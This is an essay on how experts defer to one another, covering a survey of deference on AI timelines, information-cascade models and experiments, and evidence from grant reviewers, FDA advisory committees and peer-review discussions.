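Sam Clarke asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many people worry about AI risk, to name the three sources they deferred to most. Ninety-one people replied in October 2022, and Clarke (2023) published the results in *Deference on AI timelines*. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as any other source. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk. Giving first choices more weight changed the order only slightly.

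Clarke then grouped sources whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, along with Bio Anchors, a forecasting report by Cotra. Another contained Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Kokotajlo had a cluster to himself. The five people named most often therefore fell into three clusters, though Clarke noted that other groupings were possible.

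The results only partly supported Clarke's suspicion. Respondents named a wider range of people than Clarke had expected, and more of them named themselves. But they had chosen to take part, so they may not represent even the users of the two sites. They also didn't weight the people they named, and they had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a borrowed view their own. Clarke suspected that people with their own views had been more eager to reply, partly because "it's cool to say you have inside views". One reader added that anonymity would not remove this bias, since people may dislike admitting even to themselves that they have no view of their own.

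The survey also recorded only whom each respondent deferred to, not whom those sources deferred to in turn. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to people in the main clusters, which would mean there was more deference than the results showed.

A list of names also cannot reveal a weak premise. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traced one in Cotra's 2020 report, which had centred its forecast of AGI on the 2050s. The forecast depended on an estimate of how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed to train an AI system. Cotra, who acknowledged doing very little research on this, relied mainly on a paper about six image-recognition models and assumed somewhat slower progress than it had found. She estimated progress of about 30% a year, while later data put it at about 200%. Alexander considers this the main reason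 the forecast placed AGI too late.

Anyone who took their date from the report relied on this premise, whether or not they knew it. A critic writing as Nostalgebraist had pointed out the reliance on one paper, but only as an aside to a different objection. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040, so people who deferred to her would have picked up less of the error than those who relied on the original report.

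The 2022 survey is now mainly of historical interest, and no later survey seems to have repeated its question. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, gathered estimates from 59 people at a meeting on existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, but the organisers did not ask them whom they relied on.

That survey also shows why the timing of the questions matters. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. A critic objected that the organisers had circulated memos in which prominent community members argued for this priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos and had already thought about the issue. The organisers could have settled the point by collecting everyone's reasons before circulating anything.

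### Reporting independent impressions

Tracing would be easier if people kept their own reasoning separate from their deference to others. Aird (2021) explains in *Independent impressions* that an independent impression can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered view takes account of both. The idea predates the article and, according to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, seems to have begun with a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who regretted that there was no accepted term for people's opinions before they factored in everyone else's.

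When people report only their all-things-considered views, listeners end up counting some evidence twice. Suppose Ana's analysis puts a risk at 10% and Ben's puts it at 50%. Ben hears Ana's figure, averages it with his own and reports 30%. Cleo, who has no view of her own, averages Ana's 10% and Ben's 30% and gets 20%, although the average of the two analyses is 30%. Ana's analysis gets three-quarters of the weight because Cleo counted it once directly and again as part of Ben's answer. If Ben had also stated his independent impression of 50%, Cleo could have avoided the mistake.

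Clarke's 2022 post suggests ways to explain where a view comes from in ordinary conversation. Someone might say that they put their own numbers into Cotra's framework after half an hour's thought, without examining its assumptions. Someone else might admit that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most.

A commenter on *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay about planning under uncertainty, distinguished their own forecast from the one they would hold after deferring to others. They put a 25% chance on AI fully automating AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. They deliberately kept these figures closer to their own view so that others would not base their views on secondhand opinions. Deferring would have made the median later and the range a little wider. But the commenter found the two views hard to separate, because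 their own had grown out of conversations with many people.

Complete separation may not even be desirable. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a post from March 2026, points out that a fully independent forecast would mean ignoring every existing one, learning machine learning from scratch and building a new model. The post instead recommends "mindful" deference, understanding the arguments well enough to choose whom to trust. It also warns that the average of a community's forecasts is only as good as the forecasters' independence. Mindful deference probably makes individuals better informed, but they would still need to say whom they chose to trust, because if they all chose the same person, their average would depend heavily on that person.

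### Where tracing goes wrong

Experts may sincerely misreport where their beliefs came from. People tend to think they can explain something in detail when they can't, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth." *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* suggests this may happen because people confuse markers for knowledge with the knowledge itself. An expert who knows that a good argument exists, and roughly who made it, may feel that they have worked through it. Memory also fades. In an early discussion quoted on the EA Forum, someone asked whether a view a person formed long ago counts as their impression or their belief. Dated notes and drafts can help, as can asking the expert to reconstruct the argument without looking it up.

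People also find reasons for views they already hold. A member of a research group might adopt the director's opinion and later collect three papers that support it. On the graph, that member's arrows would lead to the papers instead of the director, and the group would look more independent than it is. An investigator can ask what the member believed before reading each paper, though the answer depends on the same fallible memory.

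Hearing an argument and a conclusion together causes a similar problem. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post observed that someone who hears technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away may think the reasons persuaded them, when they deferred to the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. The investigator could present the same reasons to other people without naming the speaker and see how many find them convincing.

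Another commenter described the opposite effect, "anti-deference", in which people reject a claim because of who makes it. If a well-known sceptic of AI risk argues that progress will be slow, worried readers may become more confident that it will be fast. Sceptics could react to worried researchers in the same way. A survey limited to whom people trust would miss this, so it should also include a question about whose opinions make them more confident of the opposite.

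Finally, a shared argument doesn't prove that one person got it from another. According to the EA Forum's history of independent impressions, some writers arrived at the same distinction separately around 2017, and Gregory Lewis called the two views "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". An investigator who saw only the similarity might wrongly conclude that Lewis got the distinction from the earlier blog discussion. Citations can also mislead, because authors often cite a well-known paper for an idea they worked out themselves.

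Even when people discover an argument separately, their errors may not be independent, as Barnett's chicken-sexer example illustrates. An investigator should therefore record both who discovered an argument and which premises it uses.

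## Information cascades in theory and in the laboratory

Tracing reasoning to its sources works only if people give their reasons. But people often see only each other's conclusions, such as which drug a hospital prescribes or whether a journal rejected a paper. Two papers from 1992 showed that people who learn from one another's choices can all settle on the same wrong answer, even if each reasons perfectly and wants only to be right.

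In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes 100 people who choose one at a time between two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better than restaurant B. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, which leaves the original 51%, so the second person also chooses A. The second person would have chosen A whatever their tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same situation. All 100 people end up in A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

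### Signals that are right two times in three

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named the pattern in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their definition, a cascade occurs when a person's action does not depend on their private signal. Their basic model has two options, which are equally likely to be right. People choose in a fixed order, and each has a private signal that is right with the same probability, p > ½. The signals' errors are independent. Everyone sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

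Suppose toxicologists announce in turn whether a solvent causes cancer, and each has run a private test that is right two times in three. A positive result is twice as likely if the solvent causes cancer as if it doesn't, so by Bayes' rule it doubles the odds that the solvent does. A negative result halves them. The odds start even, so the first toxicologist announces their own result. If the second toxicologist's result conflicts with that announcement, the odds are even again. Assume that people break such ties by following their own result. The first two announcements then reveal the first two results.

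If both say yes, the third toxicologist starts from odds of 4:1. A negative result halves the odds to 2:1, which still means a 67% chance that the solvent causes cancer, so the third toxicologist says yes. A positive result would have led to the same answer. The fourth toxicologist therefore learns nothing from the third announcement and faces the same choice, as does everyone afterwards.

| Toxicologist | Own test | Announcement | Odds from announcements | Odds from all tests so far |
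|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Yes | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| 2 | Positive | Yes | 4:1 | 4:1 |
| 3 | Negative | Yes | 4:1 | 2:1 |
| 4 | Negative | Yes | 4:1 | 1:1 |
| 5 | Negative | Yes | 4:1 | 1:2 |
| 6 | Negative | Yes | 4:1 | 1:4 |

If the first two toxicologists disagree, their results cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. This repeats, two people at a time, until a pair agrees and a cascade begins. Both members of a pair are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9, so 1/9 ÷ 5/9 = 20% of cascades are wrong. Cascades also start early. The chance that none has begun after ten people is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2%.

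Even a million toxicologists announcing in sequence would have a one in five chance of settling on the wrong answer. If each reported their own result instead, the majority would be wrong about 12% of the time with 11 toxicologists and about 0.03% of the time with 101.

Bikhchandani and his co-authors assumed that people break ties by tossing a coin. The second yes may then have come from a toss, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.25. A third toxicologist with a negative result still faces odds of 1.25:1 in favor and says yes. Under this rule, about 29% of cascades are wrong. In Banerjee's formal model, people follow their own signal when indifferent. He chose this assumption because it minimizes herding.

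### Signs of a cascade

The outcome of a cascade depends on who speaks first. If the six toxicologists in the table had spoken in reverse order, all six would have said no. Investigators can't rerun the history of a real field, but they can sometimes compare groups that considered the same question separately. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, cites an experiment in which people could see which songs earlier visitors had downloaded. The experimenters ran several separate music markets, and the songs' popularity rankings were only weakly correlated across markets. Comparing groups of experts in this way works only if the groups started with similar evidence.

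Order matters even more when one person is slightly better informed. Suppose everyone knows that the first toxicologist's test is right 70% of the time. Everyone else then follows the first toxicologist, whatever their own result, and the group is right 70% of the time instead of 80%. Judges on the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority to avoid this kind of influence. Voting order may matter for the same reason in committees that assess new drugs.

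Another sign is that confidence does not grow as more people agree. In the table, the odds from the announcements stay at 4:1 however many people say yes. If toxicologists from the third onward privately stated how sure they were, those with a positive result should say 89% and those with a negative result 67%, regardless of their place in the sequence. When people pool their evidence, their confidence should usually rise as the evidence accumulates.

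Finally, a small public disclosure can end a cascade. Suppose a thousand toxicologists have said yes, and an agency then publishes one negative result from a test no better than theirs. The odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If the next toxicologist's own test is also negative, the odds become even and the toxicologist says no. Announcements carry information again, and the consensus may reverse. If toxicologists break ties by flipping a coin, even a disclosure weaker than one private test can be enough.

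Such disclosures make errors less likely to last. Bikhchandani and colleagues modelled a group of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. Without public information, the group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and to 98% with an average of ten.

One more test would hardly change a consensus based on a hundred separate tests. It would also hardly change a consensus that people enforce by punishing dissent, which Bikhchandani and colleagues expect to become more robust as more people join. A sudden collapse after minor news therefore suggests a cascade, but a stable consensus could be either well supported or enforced.

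In practice it can be hard to tell whether the news was minor. The 1992 paper suggests that a cascade may explain what happened among 84 growers in a New Mexico village. Hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. They may have been copying each other both when they adopted the corn and when they abandoned it, but eating it had also given them fairly strong evidence about its taste.

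### Cascades and reputation

A cascade can form even when nobody wants to conform. The toxicologists have no incentive to agree, and each gives the answer that their information makes most likely. They are deferring to earlier answers, and an anonymous ballot would produce the same results because they all believe what they say. An investigator would have to ask for their independent impressions, which here are their own test results.

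Reputational herding looks similar from the outside but has a different motive. In a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, managers copy earlier managers to appear capable. Banerjee points out that managers in that model gain by convincing an employer that they are right, whereas people in his model gain only by being right. Reputational herding can arise with two people, while Banerjee's model produces no inefficient herding in a group that small.

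Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the majority is wrong. Being wrong along with everyone else brings no loss, because capable people made the same mistake. Being right alone brings a gain of G, and being wrong alone brings a loss of L. Dissent is worthwhile only if 0.6G exceeds 0.4L, so a forecaster who stands to lose more than 1.5 times what they could gain will announce the majority view while thinking it is probably wrong. This is conformity, and unlike a cascade, it should disappear if the forecaster can answer anonymously and earn money for accuracy.

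### Guessing which urn

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) recreated the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark and one light. They picked an urn at random, and participants took turns looking privately at a ball drawn from it and then publicly guessing which urn it came from. The ball's colour pointed to the right urn two times in three, and participants earned money for a correct guess. When early guesses favoured one urn strongly enough to make following them rational, cascades usually formed. People therefore abandoned their own evidence without social pressure. However, someone who copied the majority without working out any odds would often have made the same guesses.

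Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments of this type to find out how well people learn from others. For each combination of a private signal and a sequence of earlier guesses, he calculated how often the signal was wrong. To earn as much as possible, a participant should contradict a signal that is wrong more than half the time, but the average participant did so only when it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. When following others was the better choice, participants earned 53% of the possible payoff, only slightly more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

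In their comment *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected to this calculation. Participants knew how accurate the signals were, but Weizsäcker had used the share of signals that happened to be right in each experiment, which could differ markedly from the true rate. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues showed that his method could make theoretical players who understood the game correctly appear biased towards their own signals.

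Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true accuracies, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. About 95% of the data were the same as Weizsäcker's.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong at which people abandon their own signal (ideal: 50%) | 68% | 61% |
| How often people followed others when they should have | 44% | 60% |

By the new estimate, participants earned 87% of what the best choice would have earned them when that choice was to follow others, and 93% when it was to follow their own signal. The 87% looks higher than it should next to Weizsäcker's 53%, because the two figures have different baselines. If the best choice is right 70% of the time, someone guessing at random already earns 71% of what it would bring. In both analyses, people gave their own signals too much weight, and the results differ only in how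 much. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three critics found hardly any such bias.

People who give their own signal too much weight are more likely to be wrong, but they help everyone who decides later. If a toxicologist reports a negative result when the odds favour yes, others can take that result into account, and enough such reports can correct a wrong cascade.

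### Separating cascades from other herding

A guess alone does not show why someone made it. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, point out that a person who always copies others will look rational in an urn experiment if their turn comes late, when copying is usually the best choice. The standard design is therefore better at detecting people who rely too much on themselves than people who rely too much on others.

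In 2004, Boğaçhan Çelen and Shachar Kariv addressed part of this problem by asking participants for a cutoff instead of a guess. Participants set the cutoff before seeing their own signal, which could take any value within a range. They would pick one option if the signal was above the cutoff and the other if it was below. Someone who set the cutoff at the end of the range was in a cascade, because no signal could change their choice. Someone with a less extreme cutoff might make the same choice as everyone else, but a strong enough signal would have changed it.

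In *Fragility of Information Cascades* (2010), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Frédéric Koessler and two co-authors asked participants directly how confident they were. Participants became more confident as they saw more matching guesses, although in the model their confidence should have stayed the same. Those with better private information, who should have broken the cascades, usually went along with them.

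March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, looked for the cause. Seven participants with signals that were right 67% of the time guessed in public, while eight others watched and guessed in private. Some of the watchers had signals that were right 86% of the time (odds of 6:1). The public guesses never contained more information than two of the weaker signals (odds of about 4:1), so these well-informed watchers should always have followed their own signal. But on average they followed the majority once it led by at least four guesses, and they would have earned more if they had never seen the other guesses.

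Three further experiments separated the possible mistakes. In one, participants saw other people's signals directly, so they only had to combine the evidence. In another, they saw guesses by computers that followed the rational strategy, so they also had to infer the signals. In the last, they saw guesses by other people and had to judge how those people had reasoned. Well-informed participants herded too much even when they could see the signals, and more so when they saw the computers' guesses. The tendency to give weaker signals too much weight came mainly from the last task, where participants wrongly thought that other people's guesses depended little on their private signals.

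Duffy and colleagues instead made people choose between getting a new private signal and seeing others' earlier guesses. They varied the chance that the correct answer had changed since those guesses. In one condition, following the earlier majority would be right 82% of the time, compared with 70% for a private signal. In another, it would be right only 58% of the time. About 63% of participants chose the better source in more than three-quarters of their decisions. Another 19% nearly always chose a private signal, and 17% nearly always chose to see others' guesses. The experimenters caution that some of these apparent types may reflect errors rather than lasting preferences.

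Real herds can therefore be more confident and harder to break than the model predicts. Even if an expert consensus survives the release of a little contrary evidence, its members may have copied one another.

### When experts can explain themselves

Experts usually do more than say yes or no. If the toxicologists in the table had stated probabilities, they would have said 67%, 80%, 67%, 50%, 33% and 20%. Each number reveals the speaker's test result, so everyone could follow the odds in the last column and no cascade would form.

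Adding a few answer options may not be enough to prevent a cascade. In their survey article, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people whose signals are right 70% of the time, and who lose the square of the distance between their answer and the truth, which is either 0 or 1. If they can answer only 0 or 1, the first person follows their signal and expects to lose 0.3. If they can also answer ½, that answer loses only 0.25, so everyone chooses it whatever their signal, and nobody learns anything from the others' answers. Five evenly spaced options work much better, but with signals that are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three. Someone surveying experts should therefore ask for percentages instead of "agree", "unsure" or "disagree".

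Sharing reasons helps if people share all of them. A large enough group would settle on the right answer if everyone saw every earlier signal and the signals were independent, which they would not be if the experts had all consulted the same AI system. But people often pass on only one or two reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a version of the model in which each person sees all the earlier choices but only the previous person's signal. Wrong cascades still form in this version and can last forever.

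The time needed to test a claim is a more serious problem for experts. Once the first toxicologist has said yes, a contrary result from a second test could at most make the odds even, so the test could not improve the second toxicologist's chance of being right. If it takes any time or money, the second toxicologist will skip it and say yes, as will everyone else, and the whole group's answer will depend on a single test. In real fields, researchers can earn credit for original results, which gives them some reason to run the test anyway.

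Stating probabilities can even do harm if listeners forget that earlier speakers have already taken account of one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a model by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin in which each person treats every earlier statement as a separate piece of evidence. In the toxicologists' case, the first two correctly state odds of 2:1 and 4:1 that the solvent causes cancer. The third has a negative test, so she multiplies these odds together, halves the result, and states 4:1. The fourth and fifth also have negative tests. The fourth states 2 × 4 × 4 × ½ = 16:1, and the fifth states 256:1, which is more than 99% confidence that the solvent causes cancer, although the five tests together favour the opposite conclusion by 2:1.

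Both 1992 papers suggest keeping the first few people from seeing one another's choices. If the first 11 toxicologists announced their results simultaneously, later ones would be wrong at most about 12% of the time instead of 20%.

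## Experiments in which experts see each other's verdicts

Guessing which urn a ball came from takes no expertise, so people may behave differently when they judge work in their own field. Researchers have tested this on working scientists, usually in three steps:

1. Each expert privately records a judgment, such as a score for a grant proposal. This captures their independent impression.
2. The experimenters show the expert other people's judgments, choosing at random whether these are higher or lower than the expert's own.
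3. The expert may revise. A control group gets the same chance to revise without seeing anyone else's judgment.

In an ordinary committee, two reviewers may agree because both noticed the same flaw. When an experiment randomly assigns which scores each reviewer sees, that flaw cannot explain why reviewers shown low scores give lower final scores than reviewers shown high ones. A control group that sees no scores shows how many people change their answer just because they are asked again.

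### Medical researchers and invented scores

Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran such an experiment in a real funding competition (*Social Influence among Experts*). They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. Reviewers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, then saw a range of scores, such as "2-5", that supposedly came from other reviewers.

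The experimenters had invented these scores, and the whole range lay either above or below the reviewer's own score. Reviewers who had given a 3, 4, 5 or 6 were randomly assigned to see higher or lower scores. Those who had given a 1 or 2 always saw higher scores, and those who had given a 7 or 8 always saw lower ones. Only the initial scores counted towards the awards.

Reviewers revised 47% of their scores after seeing invented scores attributed to other reviewers. The control group revised none of its 30 scores. All but one of the revisions went towards the invented scores, and 87% were by a single point. It made no difference whether the other reviewers supposedly came from the reviewer's own discipline or a different one.

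The reviewers were anonymous to one another, and only the competition's staff saw the revisions. Reviewers therefore risked almost nothing by standing out, which suggests that most revisions came from deference. Teplitskiy and colleagues caution that people may still fit in out of habit, even without an audience.

Reviewers with middling scores revised about half the time, whether the other scores were higher or lower. At the ends of the scale, reviewers lowered 64% of the very high scores but raised only 24% of the very low ones. Initial scores were not randomly assigned, so this difference may arise because someone who gives a 1 is surer than someone who gives an 8. But *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar imbalance after adding a second competition, with 92 reviewers, 50 proposals and $250,000 in awards. In both competitions, reviewers lowered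 their scores by more points after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Reviewers' comments in the second competition suggest that low scores prompted them to look for weaknesses they had missed, so some revisions involved re-examining the evidence.

Women revised their verdicts 12.5 percentage points more often than men, after adjustment for academic rank, citations, stated confidence and other differences. The gap was largest on proposals with few female reviewers and disappeared where about 60% of the reviewers were women. The most-cited tenth of reviewers revised about 26 percentage points less often than the less-cited half.

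Stated confidence doesn't explain these gaps, because it did not differ by gender or status before the reviewers saw the other scores. Accuracy doesn't explain them either, as far as the experimenters could measure it. Men's and women's initial scores were about equally far from the average score given by the proposal's other reviewers, and highly cited reviewers' scores were no closer to that average than anyone else's. Distance from the average is a weak measure of accuracy, though, because a reviewer who caught a flaw that everyone else missed would look inaccurate.

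### How far a rational expert should move

Experts can revise their verdicts towards other people's without conforming. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* (2019), Misha Teplitskiy said that it is generally good to take other opinions into account, especially those of serious experts. An expert who cares only about accuracy should usually revise towards the others' verdicts, and a short calculation shows how far.

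Suppose an expert's estimate of a proposal's quality is x and a peer's is y. Each equals the true quality plus an error that averages zero. The errors have variances σx² and σy² and a covariance of c. The expert combines the estimates, giving the peer a weight of w:

z = (1 − w)x + wy

The error variance of z is:

(1 − w)²σx² + w²σy² + 2w(1 − w)c

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

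w = (σx² − c) ÷ (σx² + σy² − 2c)

If the two are equally reliable, both variances equal σ², and w = (σ² − c) ÷ [2(σ² − c)] = ½. An expert who gave a 6 and learns that an equally reliable peer gave a 4 should therefore move to 5.

A higher correlation between their errors, r, does not change this distance unless the errors are identical, but it reduces how much the expert gains by moving. Averaging the two estimates cuts the error variance by 50% if the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 10% if r is 0.8.

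An expert should give less weight to a less reliable peer. If the peer's error variance is twice the expert's and their errors are unrelated, w is one-third. If the peer just repeated the expert's own estimate with added noise, c equals σx² and w is zero. The weight on the peers' average should rise with the number of peers. If k peers are all as reliable as the expert, and the errors of everyone, including the expert, are equally correlated, that weight should be k/(k + 1).

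By this standard, the medical reviewers moved too little. A range such as "2-5" implies at least two other reviewers, whose scores should together get two-thirds of the weight. The middle of the range was on average 2.75 points from the reviewer's own score, so a reviewer who considered the others equally reliable should have moved about 1.8 points. Reviewers actually moved about half a point on average. They may have had some reason to be cautious, since they knew how carefully they had read the proposal and knew almost nothing about the others. But if men and women reviewed equally well, both groups should have given the other scores the same weight, and the women, who revised more often, came closer to the benchmark.

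Rational revision also makes agreement less informative to outsiders. If two equally reliable reviewers start at 6 and 4 and both follow the rule, both end at 5. Each now has a better estimate, but without the initial scores, an investigator cannot tell whether the reviewers started at 5 and 5 or at 2 and 8.

### The drug committees' new voting rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on its hardest decisions about drugs and medical devices. Until mid-2007, members voted aloud in turn, each explaining their vote before the next person spoke. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since 1 August 2007, members have voted simultaneously, nearly always by pressing electronic buttons, and explained their votes afterwards. The FDA wanted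 to stop early votes from swaying later ones, and cited Banerjee's model of herding as a reason for the change.

Unanimous votes then fell from about 45% of questions to 26%, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a *Management Science* article covering 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. Every committee switched on the same day, so there is no control group and researchers have to infer what caused the fall.

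In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) estimate that about half of panellists would herd, meaning they would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. They estimate that this happened in 9% of the votes cast one after another.

In the model, members share an initial expectation about the right answer, and each also has a private reading of the evidence. Some members rely only on these, while the rest, the "herd types", also learn from the votes already cast. Everyone wants to vote correctly, so herding in this model is a form of deference.

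A member's private reading, s, is a number for which ½ is neutral and higher values favour the drug. Let μ be the probability that "yes" is correct, as judged before taking this reading into account. Let π be the probability the member requires before voting yes, and τ the precision of the readings. By Bayes' rule, the member votes yes if s is above:

½ − (μ − π) ÷ [2τ(μ + π − 2μπ)]

Newham and Midjord estimate π at 0.58 and τ at 1.26. With these values, the cutoff is 0.56 when μ is 0.5. If several yes votes raise a herd type's μ to 0.8, their cutoff drops to 0.31. A herd type with a reading of 0.4 then votes yes, though they would have voted no on their own. Only such reversals count as herd votes in the model. Most readings fall outside the gap between the two cutoffs, so 48% of members can be herd types while only 9% of votes are herd votes.

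Newham and Midjord used 10,466 votes on 813 questions, cast under sequential and simultaneous voting, to separate herding from agreement about strong evidence. When members vote simultaneously, nobody can follow anyone else, so how much they agree indicates how precisely they read the evidence. A member's votes across different questions indicate how cautious that member is.

Newham and Midjord estimate the share of herd types from the order of the votes cast in turn. If equally able members judge independently, three yes votes followed by three no votes are as likely as any other arrangement of the same six votes. With herding, a no vote becomes less likely after a run of yes votes. The seating plan set the voting order, and they found no link between that order and characteristics such as members' education.

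A few herd votes can greatly increase unanimity, because a single dissenter prevents it. In simulations using these estimates and an initial expectation of 50%, committees were unanimous 25% of the time when members voted in turn and 9% when they voted simultaneously. With an initial expectation of 80%, the figures were 43% and 29%. Temporary members were more likely than regular members to be herd types (55% versus 38%).

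### Herding or a narrower discussion

The *Management Science* article offers a rival explanation, in which the voting procedure affects the discussion before the vote. Members who expect to hear other people's votes and reasons can stay quiet during the discussion. If everyone votes simultaneously, members can learn what the others know only during the discussion, so they ask more questions. Those questions bring out more considerations on each side, which makes members less likely to reach the same verdict.

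*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* measures the breadth of discussions by representing each word in a transcript as a point in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. The points are more spread out when a discussion covers more topics. After the rule changed, their variance rose by an average of 3.3% per dimension. The share of questions that members addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking times became more equal.

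The article attributes 52.5% of the fall in unanimity to the wider discussion. With controls for the product, the question and the committee's membership, the new rule reduced the log-odds of a unanimous vote by 0.528, equivalent to a fall in probability from 44.5% to 32.1%. The rule also raised the diversity measure by 3.287, and each unit of diversity reduced the log-odds by 0.083, so the rule's indirect effect through diversity was a reduction of 0.273. Its remaining direct effect was a reduction of 0.247, and 0.273 ÷ (0.273 + 0.247) is 52.5%.

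This share is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from a reduction of about 0.70 to an increase of about 0.20, so the data are compatible with a large amount of herding during the vote or with none. The calculation also assumes that nothing else, such as a run of unusually difficult drugs, made discussions both wider and more divided.

Another possible cause is a change in membership. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* reports that an Act of Congress effectively excluded FDA committee members with financial conflicts, and that members' average expertise dropped sharply as a result. The *Management Science* analysis adjusts for conflicts of interest. Its results also hold within three years of the rule change and among committees where three-quarters of the members had served under both rules.

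The fall in unanimity fits both accounts, so other findings have to separate them. Herding during a vote cannot explain why members asked each other more questions beforehand. Everyone at the table hears the same discussion, so if a member's vote depends on their place in the order, a narrow discussion cannot be the reason. Newham and Midjord found that members matched the previous vote about six percentage points more often under the old rule, but any general rise in disagreement would also reduce matches. They also found that matching increased with each later seat under the old rule, by about 0.4 points per seat relative to the new rule. This is a better test of herding, but the evidence is weak (p < 0.1). The model's estimate of herd types uses more of the information in the voting order and is much more precise.

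Both accounts are probably partly right. Even the effect of voting order doesn't necessarily mean that members followed earlier votes blindly. Members voting in turn also gave reasons, and a good reason could have persuaded the next person, but the model includes only the votes. Neither account shows how much members feared dissenting. The new rule still puts each vote on the public record under the member's name, so a lone dissenter is still exposed, but only after voting.

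### Drug safety after the change

Less unanimity is an improvement only if the committees' advice doesn't get worse. The *Management Science* article reports what happened to 215 drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. A boxed warning is the agency's most serious safety label. A hazard ratio below 1 means that the problem occurred at a lower rate after the switch, adjusted for newer drugs' shorter time on the market.

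| Problem after approval | Voting in turn | Voting simultaneously | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) | 0.25 (not significant) |
| New boxed warning on a drug approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) | 0.06 (p < 0.01) |
| Stronger warning on a drug approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | 4.7 (not significant) |

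The committees recommended 72% of drugs after the change and 67% before, so they had not simply become stricter. But only the result for new boxed warnings is statistically significant, and it is based on 20 warnings. A 94% reduction also seems too large for a voting rule alone to have caused. Drugs that committees wrongly rejected rarely reach the market, so nobody can count those mistakes.

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) also combines FDA transcripts with a statistical model. It finds that deliberation makes decisions considerably more accurate, but that changing the rules of deliberation or the committee's membership does not always help.

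### When reviewers discuss a paper

Peer reviewers often discuss a paper after writing separate reviews, and their agreement afterwards can be misleading. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between members of different pairs. If the pairs had averaged their views, some of their random errors would have cancelled out, and different pairs should have agreed more. An investigator can run the same check on any expert panel by giving one question to several panels that don't communicate and comparing their answers.

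Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether reviewers herd, or follow the first speaker, in a trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for 755 papers, and the least favourable for another 789. Not everyone complied, but the openers' average initial scores still differed clearly, at 4.03 and 2.76 on a six-point scale. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the favourable group and 25% in the unfavourable group. This difference was not significant, and herding would have produced a higher acceptance rate in the favourable group.

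Reviewers' scores moved towards the average of the initial scores, whoever spoke first, and their spread shrank by about a fifth in both groups. Unlike the FDA's panellists, the reviewers had all submitted written reviews and could read each other's before the discussion began. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, too, people yielded much less once they had written down their own answer.

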